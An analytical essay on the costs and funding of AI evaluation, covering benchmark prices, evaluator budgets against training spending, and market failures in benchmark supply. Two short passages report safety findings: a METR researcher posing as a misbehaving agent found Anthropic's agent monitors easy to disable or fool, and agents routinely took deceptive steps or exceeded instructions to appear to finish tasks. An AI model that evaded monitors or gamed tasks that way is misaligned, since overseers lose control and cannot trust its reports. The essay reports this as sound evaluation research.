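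MLE-Bench has agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and spend 24 hours on each. One attempt at all 75 costs about $2,700 for the chips, or about $5,500 in total with an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview. At that price, comparing six models with three attempts each would cost about $100,000.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

The best AI models are becoming more expensive to evaluate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

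They combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance here is a transformed version of the benchmark score, and the coefficient *c* shows how the price changes over time for models with equal scores. The main estimates exclude any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points, and its uncertainty range included the possibility that the price did not fall at all.

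The two trends are compatible because they follow different models. The falling price is for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while the rising price is for whichever model has the highest score at the time, which tends to be larger or to use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of computing falls to a tenth, but a small improvement in the score requires a hundred times as much computing, so running the best model costs ten times as much as before.

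Evaluators mostly face rising costs because people want scores for new models. Across all the models in the data, the average cost of an evaluation stayed level or rose. The average for SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, but a full run cost thousands of dollars for some models.

Both trends continued in 2026. In July, about five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Fable 5's score and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Newer models at the top of the index cost much more to test. The table gives figures for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis's pages on each model.

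| Model and reasoning setting | Index score | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Output tokens for the whole index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, second-highest | 50 | $10 / $50 | 110 million | $10.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 57 | $10 / $50 | 54 million | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 65 | $8 / $40 | 275 million | $26.54 |

Token prices are a poor basis for an evaluation budget. Anthropic lowered its token prices by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the cost per task more than doubled because the newer model wrote two and a half times as many tokens. GPT-6 Astra had higher token prices than Fable 5.2 but cost less than a quarter as much per task.

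The company weights these averages by test, so multiplying them by the number of tasks does not give the total bill, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at list prices. It also read 28.3 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many, because an agent usually has to reread its earlier work at every step. That input would cost $226,000 at full price. Anthropic discounts text that its system has recently processed and stored by 98%, so the input would have cost about $4,500 if all of it had qualified. A full run therefore cost at least about $15,000 in model use, and probably more, since some of the input must have been new. In June, The Decoder put a full run of an earlier version of the index at $9,940 for Fable 5, though that figure may not account for such discounts.

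Evaluators also raise their own costs when they replace saturated tests with harder ones. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting cost $2.72 per task in September 2026. The same model at the same setting cost $10.85 per task on the October version of the company's index, which added a set of realistic coding tasks and a set of scientific research tasks for agents, and dropped three older tests. Part of the increase may come from a change in the calculation, because in June the company still used a plain average over all tasks.

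Evaluators also have more to test than before. Fable 5.1 has five reasoning settings, and the highest uses 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. Its scores on the earlier version of the index ranged from 58 to 66 across the settings. An evaluator who tests only the highest setting pays the most and learns little about how the model performs in cheaper everyday use.

### How far should an evaluator push a model?

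METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tries to find the best performance a model can reach. It lets agents work until more computing no longer improves their results, and often well past that point to be sure. Its total spending on a model therefore doesn't show how much was needed to reach the result.

A chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results allows a better estimate. It plots spending against the length of the tasks that each agent completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Dividing the spending by the task length gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

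The same agents cost far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks and still failed half of them. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, and the chart covers only a few models. But the rise appears within each model's own results, so an error in its token price would not remove it.

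An evaluator who stops at the most economical point gets a result that understates what the model can do. That may be fine for a company choosing an agent for routine work, since the company would not pay $350 an hour either. Someone testing for dangerous abilities has more reason to keep going. One possible rule is to stop when 10% more spending lengthens the tasks an agent can complete by only 1%. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but stating one would make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

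*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) argues for testing new abilities early, even though waiting would be cheaper. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an evaluation that costs $20,000 today will cost $2,000 to $4,000 next year. But as the price falls, an ability that few people could afford at first soon becomes available to many, and testing it early gives society time to prepare. The paper estimates that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year.

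How much warning an early test gives depends on how fast prices fall. Cottier cites prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues find slower declines, partly because they count all the tokens a model uses, and newer models use more of them. If a new ability costs $1,000 per use when it first appears and becomes widely affordable at $10, prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year would take two to three years to reach that point. At a factor of 900 a year, it would take about eight months, and an evaluator who waited a year for a cheaper test would get the result after the ability had spread.

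## How does evaluation spending compare with training budgets?

The nonprofit evaluator METR had annual expenses of $8.2 million in its latest available accounts. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, or 500 times as much. This ratio changes a lot depending on which figures are compared. People can cite a large gap as evidence that evaluation is underfunded, but the gap alone doesn't show that evaluators need more money.

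### What does training cost?

The narrowest measure is the cost of the *final training run*, which produces the released model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026. By these estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimates include energy and hardware depreciation during the run. In 2024, Epoch AI used the same approach on 45 leading models and found that the cost was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

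Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, instead price a run as if the developer had rented the chips:

training cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, for example, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume that developers achieve roughly 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main phase of training and pay $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

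Comparing evaluation spending with final training runs alone leaves out most of the cost of developing models, because developers also pay for experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only 9.6% of that, or $480 million, went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

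Newer figures are much larger. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion in half a year, more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI gives for all of 2025.

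Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for all purposes reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of the increase came from higher prices, because Anthropic bought some computing under short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

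OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, out of about $34 billion in total spending, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 computing budget.

### The sums side by side

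METR's figure comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the organisation under its legal name. Impala labels the accounts 2025, but the grants it lists are from 2024, so the accounts may cover 2024 instead. The table leaves out multi-year grants because counting a three-year grant as one year's money would overstate an evaluator's annual budget.

| Spender or project | Amount | Kind of sum | What it covers |
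|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion | Annual commitment | Computing for all purposes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $19 billion | Annual | All research and development |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | One quarter | Computing and infrastructure for all purposes |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | Annual | Research computing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.1 billion | Annual | Research computing |
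| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Annual | Research computing |
| METR, 2024 or 2025 | $8.2 million | Annual | All expenses |
| OpenAI's released models, spring 2024 to spring 2025 | about $480 million | One-off, several models | Final training runs |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | One-off | Prizes for questions |
| FrontierMath, first 300 problems | $110,000 to $375,000 | One-off, estimated | Authors' pay |
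| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | about $40,000 | One-off | About one attempt at each task |
| HAL with eight attempts | about $320,000 | One-off, hypothetical | Eight attempts at each task |

The main ratios follow from these figures:

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| METR to OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion ÷ $8.2 million | 1 to 610 |
| METR to Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | $4.1 billion ÷ $8.2 million | 1 to 500 |
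| METR to all of OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19 billion ÷ $8.2 million | 1 to 2,300 |
| METR to Z.ai's research computing | $216 million ÷ $8.2 million | 1 to 26 |
| HAL to OpenAI's final runs | $480 million ÷ $40,000 | 1 to 12,000 |
| HAL with eight attempts to OpenAI's final runs | $480 million ÷ $320,000 | 1 to 1,500 |

METR's budget understates what outsiders spend in total, since other evaluators and public institutes also spend money on evaluation. But METR studies models from several developers, so only part of its budget goes to any one of them. An institute would need $50 million a year to match 1% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and $500 million to match 1% of the company's computing commitment for 2026.

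OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. HAL's $40,000 would cover about 17 days of that use, and the cost of the version with eight attempts would cover about 133 days. Over 250 working days, one such researcher would use $600,000 of AI, so 14 of them would use slightly more than METR's annual budget. List prices probably overstate what this use costs OpenAI, but outside evaluators without free access have to pay close to list price.

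### How much do developers spend on their own tests?

The figures for outside evaluators exclude the tests that developers run themselves. Developers probably spend much more on testing than outside evaluators do, but the amount is hard to estimate because companies rarely disclose how they divide up their computing. Denain and Wu separate OpenAI's final training runs from its other computing, but the remaining $4.5 billion covers experiments, data generation and basic research as well as tests. That total is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on computing for internal tests in 2024, and the true figure could be far lower.

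Evaluation spending is hard to compare with training budgets partly because it is unclear what counts as a test. Developers test unfinished models repeatedly to see whether training is going well, and the same run can serve both research and safety. The cost of these tests can add up quickly. For its Pythia project, the research group EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each of 16 language models during training, or 2,464 in all, so that others could study how the models developed. Testing all of them could cost more than the training itself, according to researchers who examined the project and are cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

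Developers sometimes disclose how much work went into a benchmark but not what it cost. If each of the 5,000 reviews behind SWE-bench Verified took an hour at $150, the labour would have cost OpenAI $750,000, more than the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) goes further than most disclosures by publishing measurements of how the company allocates its computing. If developers listed testing as a separate category in such breakdowns and defined it the same way, outsiders could compare internal with external spending. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

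### Staff, computing and time

An evaluator's capacity depends on access as well as money. METR relied heavily on access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, its first assessment of this kind. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used the models in their own work. METR says this access allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

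One part of the project took a single researcher only weeks. Working inside Anthropic, the researcher posed as a misbehaving AI agent and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. Disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could with a model's written reasoning. An evaluator without inside access could not have run this test, even with ten times the budget.

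Evaluators with this kind of access still need people who can use it. In a fundraising appeal, METR says that companies' arguments about the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. To assess those arguments, METR needs staff who might otherwise work at the companies, so it has to compete with the companies' fast-rising pay.

Many AI tests need very little computing compared with what a leading developer uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. One pass through METR's RE-Bench takes 56 to 336 hours of H100 chip time, which costs $140 to $840. Other tests need far more computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has let agents run for millions of steps to study how their results improve with more computing.

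Evaluators can share some of this capacity. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it.

An evaluator with enough money can still run short of time. With enough chips, an evaluator could run all 75 of MLE-Bench's day-long competitions at once and finish in a day instead of two and a half months, but no budget could shorten that further if the agent uses its full time. People then have to examine the results, because a passing score doesn't prove that the agent did the task properly. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive steps or exceeded their instructions to finish a task or appear to finish it.

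METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but it now thinks regular assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to judge the risk that AI agents act against their developers' wishes. These assessments also depend less on release dates. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered February and March 2026 and came out in May.

### Is evaluation underfunded?

There is good evidence that some evaluators are short of money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academic groups, public safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of testing agents. Spending $320,000 on repeated runs is a small expense for a developer but a large one for a university group, which usually has no budget for it.

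METR calls hiring the main constraint on its work and says fundraising constrains its hiring "to some degree". That wording is modest for a fundraising appeal, where an organisation has reason to stress its needs, and METR's accounts fit it fairly well. According to Impala, METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, leaving $5.4 million in net assets. METR wasn't about to run out of cash, but $5.4 million would cover only about eight months of spending, which is not much for an employer that wants to offer permanent jobs at high pay.

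In mid-2026, METR reported that it had hired strong researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, thanks partly to generous donors. This suggests that the shortage had eased and that METR could use extra money to hire staff, which supports the case for having given it more. But a reader of the earlier appeal argued that METR had already won a large grant and could probably raise money elsewhere, so small donors might do more good by giving to another group.

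The ratios in the table are weaker evidence, because the cost of measuring an ability has no fixed relation to the cost of producing it. If a model answers 60% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the model cost $1 million or $1 billion to train.

The ratio of evaluation spending to training budgets can also fall simply because training budgets grow faster. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing by a factor of about 4 a year, and OpenAI's by about 3, according to Epoch AI. If an evaluator doubled its budget every year, that budget would still halve each year as a share of Anthropic's computing spending. It is more useful to compare an evaluator's budget with the cost of its tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, so even an evaluator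 that doubles its budget every year may not be able to afford to keep giving every new leading model the same tests. These rising costs are a stronger argument for more evaluation funding than the size of training budgets, though evaluators can offset part of the increase with shorter tests.

In some scientific fields, evaluation already costs more than training. Training one network for The Well, a collection of physics and biology simulations, costs about $30 in chip time, but testing a network design on the full collection takes 80 such training runs. The 80-to-1 ratio mostly reflects how small the networks are and how many different problems a good design has to handle. The comparison leaves out what the designers spent on earlier experiments, just as the cost of a large language model's final training run does.

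An expensive benchmark can save a field money by letting researchers reuse its results. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search automatically for good neural network designs, took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's AI chips to build. Its makers trained the networks in advance and published the results, so researchers can now look up a result instead of using between one and more than 100 chip-hours on each comparison.

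Extra money may also buy poor tests, which complicates the claim that evaluation is underfunded. In the original version of TAU-bench's airline test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Running that benchmark eight times would measure a misleading score more precisely. On two of HAL's benchmarks, errors in the computing environment affected roughly 40% of the runs, so paying an engineer to fix them might have improved the results more than further runs. Evaluators also pay for the same tests twice. An independent reproduction of HAL cost $46,000, more than the original. Reproductions are a useful check, but part of that money could have gone to new tests if the two projects had shared detailed results.

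### How could someone show a shortfall?

Evaluation is short of money if there are tests that nobody pays for even though their benefit would exceed their cost. A simple way to estimate the benefit is:

expected benefit = chance that the result changes a decision × value of the better decision

Going from one attempt to eight on HAL would cost an extra $280,000. If the more precise scores had a 1% chance of changing a decision, the decision would have to be worth at least $28 million to justify the extra runs. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release could easily have that much at stake, but a small company choosing a customer-service agent would not. The benefits add up when many companies use the same scores, even if none of them would pay for the runs alone.

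Nobody has made such estimates for the field as a whole, but individual cases can help. HAL's researchers skipped a $20,000 evaluation for lack of money, though this doesn't show that the result would have mattered. Stronger evidence would be a serious fault found after a model's release, where an evaluator had proposed a suitable test beforehand but could not pay for it. Funders could help by publishing how many evaluation proposals they considered good but turned down for lack of money.

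It would also help if evaluators recorded why they dropped each test. Larger grants would be the obvious remedy if evaluators mostly lacked money for staff or model use, but wouldn't help if they mostly lacked access to a model or enough time before its release.

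## Why might markets produce too few good benchmarks?

A benchmark can go unfunded even when it is worth far more than it costs, because most of the benefit may go to people other than the buyer. Economists have long used this argument to explain why companies do too little basic research, and Esposito and Zhang apply it to AI benchmarks. They expect good benchmarks to be scarce even when there are many weak ones.

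### Which parts of a benchmark are public goods?

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once and that its provider cannot easily withhold from those who don't pay. Published test items fit this description fairly well. Any number of universities can download the SWE-bench items, and none of them has to pay. Showing a published table of scores to one more reader costs nothing extra. The benefits go to researchers, regulators, companies choosing an AI system and the public, while the benchmark's makers pay for the experts, checks and software.

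Unlike with street lighting, some uses of published test items make them less useful to others. Any number of researchers can run the same test without interfering with one another, but a developer who trains a model on the items makes the scores less informative for everyone.

Benchmark makers can restrict access to some other parts, and so charge for them.

| Part of a benchmark | Can many people use it at once? | Can the maker keep out those who don't pay? |
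|---|---|---|
| Published items and grading code | Yes, until models train on them | No |
| Published scores | Yes | No |
| Private holdout | Yes, if the maker tests their models | Yes, by refusing to test a model |
| Paid report | Yes | Mostly, until readers pass on its findings |
| Early access to results | Yes | Yes, for a limited time |

These restrictions let some companies earn money from evaluation, but they also reduce the benefit to society. Giving one more reader access to a paid report costs almost nothing, so when the price keeps someone out, they lose the use of the report with almost no saving to anyone else. A score also works poorly as a common standard if few people can see it. Benchmark makers often have to choose between earning more from a benchmark and making it useful to more people.

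### Esposito and Zhang's model

The model starts from the fact that nobody can observe an AI system's true quality directly. People see only a score:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is any predictable gap between a system's score and its quality, such as the boost from training on the test items. Noise is random error. Validity is how well the benchmark's items separate the best current systems. If validity halves, the typical random error doubles.

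An item adds most to a benchmark's validity when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems. It adds less if developers have seen it or trained for its format.

Suppose a benchmark has three equally weighted items, with difficulties of 60, 70 and 80. An item counts as 1 when the best systems' ability equals its difficulty, 0.5 when the two are 10 points apart, and 0 when they are 20 or more points apart. With the best systems at 70, validity is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. Once they reach 90, only the hardest item still counts, and validity falls to 0.5. The typical random error is then four times as large. If it rises from 1 point to 4, a system that is truly 2 points better than its rival will score lower than that rival about 36% of the time, up from about 8%.

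To restore a benchmark's validity, its makers need new items that match the ability of the best systems. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises ever faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. If so, benchmarks become more expensive to renew each time AI improves.

A funder who cared about society as a whole would keep spending on benchmarks until an extra dollar added only a dollar of social value. A private producer stops earlier because it captures only a share of that value. Esposito and Zhang call this share alpha.

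For example, suppose a benchmark's social value in dollars is 200 × √investment, and the only cost is the investment itself. An extra dollar of investment then adds 100 ÷ √investment to social value. This equals one dollar at an investment of $10,000, which is the best amount for society. If alpha is 0.1, the producer gets only 10 ÷ √investment from the extra dollar, so the producer does best by investing $100. For any alpha in this example, the producer invests alpha squared times the best amount for society.

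| Share captured (alpha) | Producer's investment | Social value | Social value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 25% | $625 | $5,000 | $4,375 |
| 10% | $100 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

The producer in the last row has good reason to invest $100 instead of $10,000. The $100 investment brings in $200, for a profit of $100, while the $10,000 investment would bring in only $2,000, for a loss of $8,000.

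The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. If social value grew with the fifth root of investment rather than the square root, a producer with an alpha of 0.1 would invest 5.6% of the optimum instead of 1%.

The shortfall also depends on whether producers can choose how much to spend. Some benchmarks are closer to all-or-nothing projects. A producer who captures a tenth of a benchmark's value (an alpha of 0.1) would build any of these worth more than ten times its cost, and would pass up only those worth between one and ten times their cost. However, producers can nearly always do a little less checking or upkeep, so markets may supply the most valuable benchmarks but leave too many errors in them.

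### Which parts of the model have evidence?

The claim that private producers invest less than would be best for society follows from assuming that extra spending brings diminishing returns and that producers capture only part of the social value. The size of the shortfall depends on alpha, which nobody has measured. Esposito and Zhang list its value as an open question and suggest that it may vary between fields.

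The evidence that benchmarks wear out is much better. AI systems surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a 2019 set of language tasks, within 18 months of its release, according to research that Esposito and Zhang cite. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also rose steeply within months.

The evidence on replacement costs is mixed. The pay data from micro1 and the rising fees for FrontierMath problems both fit the assumption that the hardest items need scarce experts. But AI can now write some kinds of mathematics problem cheaply, and computers can check some proofs. If AI takes over more of the writing and checking, the cost of new items may not keep rising ever faster, even as the items get harder.

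### Why weak benchmarks may be plentiful

Benchmarks in general are plentiful. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 benchmarks for AI safety alone. Esposito and Zhang attribute this abundance to a second market failure, in which companies gain from tests that make their own products look good.

In the model, a company can also spend effort on changing how much each item counts. Suppose one company's system scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and a rival's scores 65 and 80. If the two subjects count equally, the rival wins by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for 70% of the total, the first company wins by 74 to 69.5, though neither system has changed. The incentive to seek such a change grows with the rewards for a high score and with the company's influence over the benchmark.

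Esposito and Zhang think a benchmark's makers are less likely to alter the weights openly than to choose favourable subjects, leave out certain kinds of failure, or retire a test once its results become inconvenient.

Dave and colleagues compare AI abilities to what economists call credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge for themselves. Buyers use benchmark scores because they cannot assess the systems directly, and for the same reason they have trouble telling whether the scores come from a good test. Few customers may therefore notice when a benchmark producer spends more on validity.

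High scores are valuable to companies. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that companies often create and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another worried that such benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that companies can also publish only the results on which their models do well, and that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers did on some benchmarks.

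One statistical test gave less cause for concern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report or publish scores selectively. It counted a benchmark as a possible target if a leading developer had published at least one score on it. Across 20 versions of the analysis, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This is evidence against a large, general distortion of scores, but the test could have missed a small one. The definition of a target is also broad, since it groups a benchmark that one company promoted with a standard test that every company reports.

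### Don't benchmark makers already get rewards?

One objection is that people keep making benchmarks without selling them. Researchers get citations and jobs, companies get publicity, and AI developers need tests for their own work. These rewards can be substantial. Co-authorship was the only reward for most questions accepted into Humanity's Last Exam. In the model, such rewards raise alpha because they give the producer a larger share of the benefit.

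However, the rewards may not go to the work that makes a benchmark good. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models. Some of its findings support the objection. Of the benchmarks, 87% had public code, compared with 44% of other papers on the same subjects, and their makers updated it more often. But when two researchers tried to run the code, only 39% of the benchmarks worked without changes.

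Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by prominent researchers and benchmarks with code that ran immediately were cited at a higher rate. They found no such link for code that scored better on automated quality checks. These are correlations, and high-quality code doesn't guarantee sound test items. Still, they suggest that researchers get more academic credit for some things users notice at once, such as working code and a famous name, than for less visible work.

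*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers often knew they should clean their data and repeat their experiments, but skipped these steps because of limited time or other constraints.

A single alpha for the whole benchmark hides this difference. Suppose a research group captures 50% of the value of launching a benchmark but only 5% of the value of maintaining it. If both kinds of spending followed the square-root curve in the example, the group would spend 25% of the ideal amount on the launch and 0.25% of the ideal amount on maintenance.

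Publicity could also persuade companies to share tests they already have. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a regional collection of benchmarks from universities, public institutions, professional groups and companies. A company that contributed an internal test would get public recognition and learn which AI systems from around the world did best on the tasks it cared about. It would also benefit from other contributors' tests. But the proposal leaves open who would maintain the benchmarks and pay for the computing.

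The strongest reason to expect plenty of testing is probably that developers need it themselves. OpenAI paid for SWE-bench Verified and the first 300 FrontierMath problems. But a company that needs a test for its own decisions has little reason to publish it. Li and colleagues note that companies rarely share their internal tests or open them to outside scrutiny.

Esposito and Zhang argue that many organisations are paying separately to solve the same problem. If ten companies each spend $100,000 on similar private tests, they spend $1 million, and an eleventh company can't use any of the tests. A shared benchmark could cost $500,000 and still be cheaper. The saving depends on how similar the organisations' needs are, since a hospital and a bank may need different tests. Total spending on evaluation could therefore be high even while public benchmarks are short of money.

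### What did TREC return on its money?

*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) is a rare attempt to measure the value of a public benchmark programme. NIST started TREC in 1992 to help researchers compare search systems. Its test collections consist of documents, queries and human judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. The first TREC collections had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use before then. Rowe, Wood and colleagues argue that few organisations would have built such collections alone, because others would have received part of the benefit.

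The researchers surveyed people who worked on search technology and received 404 responses. Their estimates draw on the answers of the 93 respondents who worked for US organisations. Since TREC's services had no ordinary market price, the researchers asked respondents how much value TREC had added to their organisation's research. They suggested an amount and raised or lowered it until the respondent's answer changed.

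The first amount depended on the size of the organisation. For a group with four researchers who had used TREC for five years, it was half the cost of the researchers over that period, plus a membership fee for a data consortium. At about $146,000 per researcher per year, including overheads, half the cost was about $1.5 million. A respondent who agreed that TREC had been worth at least the first amount then saw a higher figure, up to ten times the full cost of the researchers.

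Rowe and colleagues estimated the benefit to organisations that had not answered by assuming that these organisations gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that had.

| Benefits, 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars | Reported in the survey | Including the estimate for other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $90.2 million | $125.9 million |
| Universities and government laboratories | $14.8 million | $27.1 million |
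| Total | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The last row discounts later benefits and costs by 7% a year. Support for TREC cost $29.0 million before discounting, and taking part in the workshops cost researchers about another $1 million. The study's text also gives a support cost of $41.7 million, but the itemised amounts add up to $29 million. Three of the same researchers later gave a similar figure for public support (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011). Even if support cost $41.7 million, the benefits would be more than twice the costs.

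The benefit figures are much less certain than the cost figures. About 86% of the reported benefits came from at most 28 company respondents, so a few answers could have changed the total a lot. The researchers acknowledge that the first amount in this kind of survey can influence the final answer. They recruited people through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society, which probably brought in many who valued the programme. NIST commissioned the study and had an interest in a good result.

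Rowe and colleagues compared TREC with a world in which no similar programme existed. They concede that another government agency might eventually have created one, in which case TREC's contribution would be smaller. The benefits also came from workshops and shared research methods, not only from test collections.

On the other hand, the totals leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents estimated that web search took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. From this, the researchers calculated that without TREC, US internet users might have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. At $1 an hour, that time would be worth about 20 times all the other benefits combined. The researchers excluded it because the estimates were highly subjective and people might have searched less if it had taken longer.

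Companies also benefited from TREC. NIST quotes IBM's conclusion that taking part had helped improve its products and services. But the estimated annual benefit peaked at $14.0 million in 1998 and had fallen to $8.5 million by 2009. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when search companies' collections outgrew its own. Past returns are therefore a poor guide to the benefits of an outdated benchmark.

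A private organisation running TREC at the same cost would have had to capture about 20% to 30% of the measured benefits to break even. The study's survey also asked what similar services would be worth over the next year if another organisation took over from NIST. The answers added up to $5.2 million, compared with annual costs of about $1.7 million. Taken at face value, this suggests that fees could have covered the costs. But respondents did not have to pay the amounts they gave, and some could have avoided paying by waiting, since TREC released its papers to non-participants about six months after the workshop.

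A high return doesn't prove that TREC needed a larger budget, because the ratios are averages over all the money spent. In the square-root example, social value is 20 times the cost when alpha is 0.1. It is still twice the cost at the ideal budget, where an extra dollar adds only a dollar of value. If TREC's returns followed the same curve, a ratio between 3 and 5 would mean that it had too little money. Nobody has estimated TREC's curve, and doing so would require comparing its results at different levels of funding.

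## What have philanthropic grants paid for?

Foundations can pay for benchmarks that mostly benefit other people, because they don't need to earn anything in return. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents through a single call for proposals that opened in 2023. It has given more than that to Epoch AI, which makes benchmarks and does other research. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up.

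### How a request for proposals works

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals, inviting applications for funding to create benchmarks of agents doing "consequential real-world tasks". Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within 5 to 20 years, while others thought this was hype. Most existing tests were self-contained questions or simple errands on the web, which could not settle the disagreement. The foundation hoped that harder, more realistic tests would bring the two camps closer together, because good results should lead sceptics to take the risks more seriously and poor results should make worried experts a little less concerned.

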